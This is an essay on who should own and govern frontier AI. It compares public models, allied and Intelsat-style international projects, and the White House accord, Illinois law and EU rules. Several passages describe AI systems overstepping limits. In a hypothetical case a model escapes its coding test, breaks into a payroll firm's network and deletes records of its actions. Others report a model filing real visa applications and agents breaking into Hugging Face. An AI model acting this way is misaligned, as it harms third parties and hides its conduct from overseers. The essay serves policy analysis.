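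The developers of Apertus found it to be the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests. They also found that the larger version was well behind similar models in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says fully open models lag partly because there is data they cannot use.

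The team released version 1.5 of Apertus in July 2026, after training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. It reasons better and can interpret images, but the Zurich agency Liip still had not used it for clients, because too many of its answers went beyond the sources it was given. Apertus does better at translation. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including confidential ones from its migration office, without sending them to commercial providers.

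India instead gives private domestic developers money and computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the government might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Kalash thinks governments should keep such stakes passive and also bargain for other benefits, such as affordable computing for universities and a guarantee that the company will keep supplying critical public services. On those terms, India would get a domestic supplier and perhaps a profit, but Sarvam's private owners would still decide what to build and release.

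### What a model behind the frontier can limit

A public model can protect its users from losing access to AI. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says that Switzerland needs its own AI because it cannot count on access to foreign models. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites the American export order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models in June. An office that ran Apertus on its own computers could have kept working.

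Apertus probably does less to hold down prices, because private companies already publish free models that are much closer to the frontier. Those companies could stop at any time, whereas a public developer would not lose sales by continuing to publish.

Neither benefit does much about the power Cotra describes, which a company would gain if its AI became far more capable than everyone else's. Faster progress would make a two-year gap matter even more. A public option also gives nobody the right to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, so it isn't enough on its own for those who argue that someone besides investors and owners should have that right.

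A public model at the frontier would matter more, but the Pentagon could have used one to get around Anthropic's refusal in February 2026. Public ownership would not guarantee caution. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating AI as a commons, but it traces AI's dangers to an economy that pursues endless growth. A government that built AI mainly to make its economy grow faster than its rivals' would have much the same reason to hurry as a company.

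Schlag describes the next version of Apertus, due in 2027, as the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. Switzerland would need many times more computing power to reach the frontier, which is why some proposals would have countries share the cost.

### An allied partnership led by the United States

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, probably including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and allied countries get technology, contracts and early access partly according to how much they pay. The AI partnership would grow in stages:

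1. The members commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. They build a data centre, which Belfield would put in the United States under the protection of its security agencies, and train a frontier model there as a pilot.
3. If the pilot goes well, they decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership.
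5. Rival countries such as China stay outside, but the partnership gives them information or allows inspections to show that it is not preparing to attack them.

The fourth step would end independent private development at the frontier without a formal ban. Developers could join the partnership, adapt its models, or train smaller ones of their own.

The partnership would hold the trained models and either provide access to them online or send the weights to licensed companies and public agencies in each country. Belfield compares these licensees to power stations that get their fuel from a central enrichment plant. Inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the weights or give the models dangerous new abilities.

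Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, because equal votes could lead to deadlock or leave the US outvoted. Allies and companies could object or withdraw, but they would have no formal power to stop a model.

He ranks the allied partnership against private development and a purely American project on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to the debate. He concedes that the partnership would concentrate development further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but thinks rising costs are already concentrating it. He wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

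Belfield's cost argument has weakened since he made it in 2024. He thought that a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the largest corporate investments ever, and that a company building one would be risking its existence. Anthropic alone has since made commitments on that scale. Private investors have so far been willing to fund frontier AI, so governments would need a reason other than a shortage of money to join forces.

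### CERN for AI and the American project

Supporters of joint development often call for a "CERN for AI". European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because large accelerators were too expensive for any one of them. Its members have approved each new machine separately, so they never had to commit to the whole programme at once. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan worth €100 billion over five to seven years.

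CERN does basic science, publishes its results and has worked with scientists from rival countries. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage rules out that kind of openness for frontier AI. A CERN for AI that published everything would be more like a very large Apertus. If it kept its models secret, it would resemble CERN mainly in how it was funded.

The allies could also build a laboratory without the United States. They have Dutch chipmaking machines, Asian chip factories, and skilled researchers in Britain and Canada. Belfield considers this a second-best option, useful mainly as a threat in negotiations, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection.

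Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the United States to act mostly alone. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that the country would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Researchers from the leading companies would work in a secure facility, and the government would probably use contracts or a joint venture to involve the companies rather than seizing them outright. He also favored such a project, because he did not trust start-ups to keep superintelligence secure or under control.

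By early December 2026, the government had blacklisted one AI company and restricted two of its models, but had not merged the leading developers into a national project. It is too early to call Aschenbrenner's forecast wrong, because its deadline has not passed.

### Intelsat, a joint project that governments actually built

In 1960, AT&T, which handled nearly all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. American officials worried that the system would create a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. They wanted satellites to reach poorer countries too, partly to win influence there before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company owned half by telecommunications carriers and half by the public, with three of its fifteen directors appointed by the president.

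Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 as an international organisation to own the global satellite system. COMSAT managed it, and other companies competed to build the satellites.

Members provided capital and received a return on it, and their votes depended on how much they expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5% as new countries joined. It could therefore block anything, but for 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5% if the members did not agree within 60 days.

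The United States could not award a contract alone. If every European member opposed a contract, it could still pass after 60 days with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia, which together had 8.5% of the votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to take management away from COMSAT. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later made Intelsat less useful to rich countries, and the end of the Cold War removed much of America's interest in it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

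Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. The American government could have built the satellite system alone, but it gained more influence abroad by sharing it. Forethought also acknowledges large differences between that system and AGI. AGI would be much more important militarily, private companies own most of the chips, and the United States needs its allies' chip factories and machinery in a way that it never needed their satellites. This dependence could make a partnership more attractive to the United States and give its allies more bargaining power.

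The loss of American control after 1973 may be the hardest part to copy. The United States accepted it in return for a dominant position early on, when it expected to make the most important decisions. Unlike its early lead in satellites, an early lead in AGI might let it refuse a new agreement, because by the time negotiations began, its AI could be so capable that it no longer needed its partners' money, chips or consent.

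### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill tries to deal with this problem in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out at first to make it easier for China to join later. Members would forbid training frontier models outside the project, and companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI would work for it as contractors. Companies could also buy shares, but only countries would vote.

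The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need another 14.7 percentage points, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%.

MacAskill also proposes physical controls in case the United States ignores the votes. About half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down all of the data centres. The switches would have to work even if American soldiers were guarding the data centres. If the technology allows it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could decrypt them alone. Encryption gives less protection while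 a model is running, because the data centre then has to use the weights.

| | Who decides | What happens to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Each member state has one vote | They can continue |
| Intelsat in 1964 | Votes depend on use, with an American majority | Members may not set up separate regional systems |
| Belfield's partnership | The US government, after consulting others | They lose access to the newest chips |
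| MacAskill's project | The United States has 52%, but needs allies for major decisions | Members forbid frontier training |

Countries outside the project would get part of its equity and cheap access to its models if they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a broader one may not be feasible.

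### One project or several?

A single project would remove the commercial race between Western companies. It could stop training for six months without losing customers to a domestic competitor or needing permission under antitrust law. It would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build an AI that escapes control. If each of *n* projects has an independent probability *a* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

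1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

With *a* at 5%, four projects have an 18.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, compared with 5% for a single project. But merging them would create an additional risk *s* that somebody uses the single project to seize power. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*),

which is lower than 18.5% only if *s* is below about 14%. These numbers are invented, and the risks are not really independent. If the companies use similar methods and make the same mistakes, merging them prevents fewer catastrophes than the formula suggests.

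Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats a power grab as a more serious danger than a commercial race. When there are several developers, each has rivals with the expertise and commercial incentive to expose hidden loyalties in its models. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best models, which gives everyone else some of the same capabilities. A single project could promise outside checks and broad access, but its leaders might abandon those promises once they had enough power. Another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, suggests that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

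The events of 2026 give some support for having several developers. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar problems in their own systems. Officials running a single secret project would have had no competitors to compare themselves with, and could have classified the incident. But a project under less commercial pressure might have tested its agents more carefully.

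Better security is another common argument for a single project. Belfield says that protection against a foreign state could require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices. Companies are unlikely to accept such measures unless their competitors must too. But the government could impose them on several companies, and a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project involving many countries could stop the technology from spreading. Klaus Fuchs, one of the Soviet spies in the wartime bomb project, was a British citizen.

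The effect on competition with China is also uncertain. Pooling chips could increase the American lead and leave more time for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. Stopping an American project created to win a race might also be politically difficult.

Forethought's 2024 note concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", while MacAskill tentatively favours an international project. They differ partly because he especially wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, and because his project's founding members would have vetoes and shutdown switches that a purely American project would lack. Belfield's partnership has no such vetoes, so the objection to centralisation applies to it more strongly. Even MacAskill's safeguards depend on allies being willing to shut down the world's most valuable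 data centres during a dispute with the United States.

Both Forethought pieces are very tentative, and the 2024 note says that the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects. It suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to the frontier with several companies that could adapt and sell them. It also suggests keeping developers separate but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The government would not have to build any AI under this second design, but it would need a regulator able to refuse approval.

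## Private ownership under public rules: the White House accord, Illinois and the European Union

A company does not need a regulator's approval to train or sell a frontier model in the United States or the European Union (EU). Governments have left the owners' shares and voting rights alone, but have begun to tell companies how to check their models and whom to inform about problems. The EU can also order a model off its market.

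The White House accord of September 2026, an Illinois law and the EU's AI Act differ greatly in how much they constrain a company. Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $60 billion is about to release a model in March 2028. In a routine coding test, the model left its test environment, entered a payroll firm's network and deleted the records of what it had done. The break-in hurt nobody. The safety team wants three months to fix the problem, a delay that would cost the company about $1.2 billion in revenue. The chief executive wants to release the model next week.

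### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
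2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Listed companies already check their accounts in much the same way. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress made most of these checks compulsory and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The AI accord has no such body and no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

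In the example, the safety team would take its concerns to the board committee, which could side with the chief executive and let the launch go ahead. The committee's independence depends on who elects the board. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and Elon Musk elects SpaceX's. The external auditor would report to the same committee, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the public.

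An internal team may also fail to persuade its managers. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. He gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. He has no background in technology (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

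Its first public test came from an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The Force then said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents and remedy any harm, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

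The Force asked Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, to design the reporting process. Anthropic may therefore soon have to report its mistakes to someone who has tried to exclude it from military business, and it might reasonably worry about how officials would use its reports.

Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. Meanwhile, three federal agencies published voluntary incident guidance. The Force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, according to the software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own accidental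 violations can usually avoid a penalty.

The Force met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that the companies would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord has produced a timetable, but nobody can judge the audits yet.

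### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The act covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

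From 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it decides whether to release a model. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them evades oversight (Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026)). Covering internal models matters because in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios, a small group keeps the best AI for itself.

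In Illinois, an independent auditor must check every year whether the company follows its framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full audit report, and the public gets a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). California and New York have similar laws but do not require annual audits.

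The company in the example would first have to decide whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident". The definition covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only outside a controlled test and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Its lawyers could argue that a coding test is a controlled test. The safety team could answer that the model had left the test and that nobody had been testing it for deception. If the safety team is right, the company has 72 hours to inform the state.

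The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to release it. The annual audit might be months away, and the auditor would compare the company's conduct with its own framework. A company with vague standards could therefore release a riskier model than a company with strict standards and still pass its audit.

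Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Waiting three months would cost the company 400 times the larger penalty, so bad publicity might deter it more than a fine.

The law also stops Illinois towns and cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An Illinois city therefore could not regulate AI the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated genetic engineering in 1977, when Congress would not.

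The federal government may challenge the law too. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group to fight state AI laws in court, and a new task force in the department has taken over its work (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, are presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

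The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

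The company in the example could still launch next week, because the Commission does not approve models in advance. But if it then refused an order to fix or withdraw the model, the fine could reach $1.8 billion. If *p* is the probability that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, and the company considers only money, refusing the safety team's delay pays when

*p* × 1.8 < 1.2,

or when *p* is below two-thirds. This makes the fine a serious deterrent, though not a decisive one. Losing access to the market could cost more. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, it would lose up to $1 billion for every month that it could not sell its models there. It could reduce that danger by launching in the United States first and bringing the model to Europe after the repairs, which would protect Europeans and leave everyone else exposed.

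| | White House accord | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must disclose | Nothing to the public | Safety framework, risk summaries and critical incidents | Serious incidents, and technical documents when the Commission asks |
| Who audits | An auditor the company hires | An independent auditor the company hires, every year | The Commission or experts it appoints, when it chooses to |
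| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | State officials, with a redacted summary for the public | The Commission |
| Who can stop a release | The company | The company | The company, though the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers by early December 2026. That isn't much evidence of weakness after four months, since the Commission can start with confidential document requests and informal talks. But it means nobody knows whether the Commission would withdraw an American model that European businesses rely on.

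The European rules also have a gap that Illinois tried to close. They mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so they might not cover a model that an American company used only in its own laboratories.

### Who checks the auditors

An auditor hired by the company it audits may lose that client by reporting bad news. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it.

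Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. AB 1405 would require them to enrol with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some legal protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to get certified, but they would also want the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to be willing to revoke the approval of those that are too lenient.

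Auditors also need standards to audit against. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. These firms can probably check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but deciding whether those tests were good enough is much harder.

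### Licences, utilities and separate companies

Licensing would change the example the most, because the company could not sell the model until a regulator judged it safe, as with nuclear reactors. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make developers put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety rules, but predicts that divided government will make any new law uncertain.

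One objection to licences is that they protect dominant companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of revenue for the company in the example, but 10% for a company with $500 million in revenue. A high computing threshold would spare most small developers, but it would not help a new company trying to compete at the frontier.

Another proposal is to treat AI companies as public utilities, like private electricity companies whose prices a regulator controls. The regulator usually lets such a company collect

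*O* + *rB*,

where *O* is its operating costs, *B* is the capital it has invested and *r* is the return the regulator allows. This would stop an AI company with little competition from overcharging its customers, but it could also encourage the company to grow faster. If investors require a return of 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every additional $100 billion of data centres earns the owners an extra $2 billion a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962.

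Utilities normally must also serve every customer on fair terms. Such a duty might prevent an AI company from keeping its best model for itself, as one of Cotra's rules would. It might also have forced Anthropic to sell Claude to the Pentagon without the company's limits on using it for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have suggested structural separation, among other remedies. A company that sells cloud computing, for example, could not also own a model developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then have no reason to favour their own models over those of their cloud customers. But separation would not give anyone the power to stop a model's release. It could also increase the influence of capital markets, because Google's AI laboratory could no longer draw on the profits of Google's other businesses and would have to raise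 money from investors, as Anthropic does.

### Can the regulator stay independent?

Unlike the fund in Senator Sanders's bill, a regulator that owns no shares does not lose money when it delays a model. But governments can have other reasons to be lenient. The Force is chartered to address AI's dangers while avoiding overregulation, and Clayton had rejected a pause in AI development before he took charge (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and making it safe.

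A regulator also depends on the companies for much of what it knows, because they can usually pay experts more than a government could. Some important information never appears in a product. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Without this disclosure, a regulator might not notice that progress was accelerating until a much more capable model was ready for release.

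The companies also spend heavily on politics. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored his state's AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

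New York's law became weaker before it took effect. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but negotiations with the governor reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, the same amounts Illinois later chose. Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill, which may have contributed to the change, but the governor also wanted to bring the law closer to California's.

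Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who were "captive to special interests" (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to none. They may sincerely want regulation, or they may have seen that this law would burden them little. Their support for a licensing law that could stop their own models would be better evidence of their motives.

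The side that spends more does not always win. In the November elections, 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about dangerous models.

### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

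Didech and Clayton both compare AI with aviation, which governments made much safer without owning the aircraft manufacturers. Governments also regulate medicines without owning the drug companies. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the time the company gave up, doctors had discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

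These cases are good evidence that a regulator can control a private company without owning it. But Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by refusing to approve it, and an airliner cannot carry passengers without a safety certificate. The accord and the Illinois law give no official that kind of power, and the EU can use its power only after it has found a problem. The comparison therefore supports licensing much better than it supports the current rules.

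Even a strong regulator can come to rely too much on the industry it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Clayton has praised the government for promoting aviation and safety together, but Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to argue that this duty conflicted with safety.

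AI regulators would also have less evidence to work with. Engineers know how to test a wing, and drug companies can try a medicine on a few hundred people before millions take it, but Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge could not show whether its models were dangerous. A company can sell an AI model even when the evidence about it is inconclusive, which is not allowed for a medicine. Under a rule like the one for medicines, the company in the example would have to show that its repairs worked, and with today's tests that could take much longer than three months.
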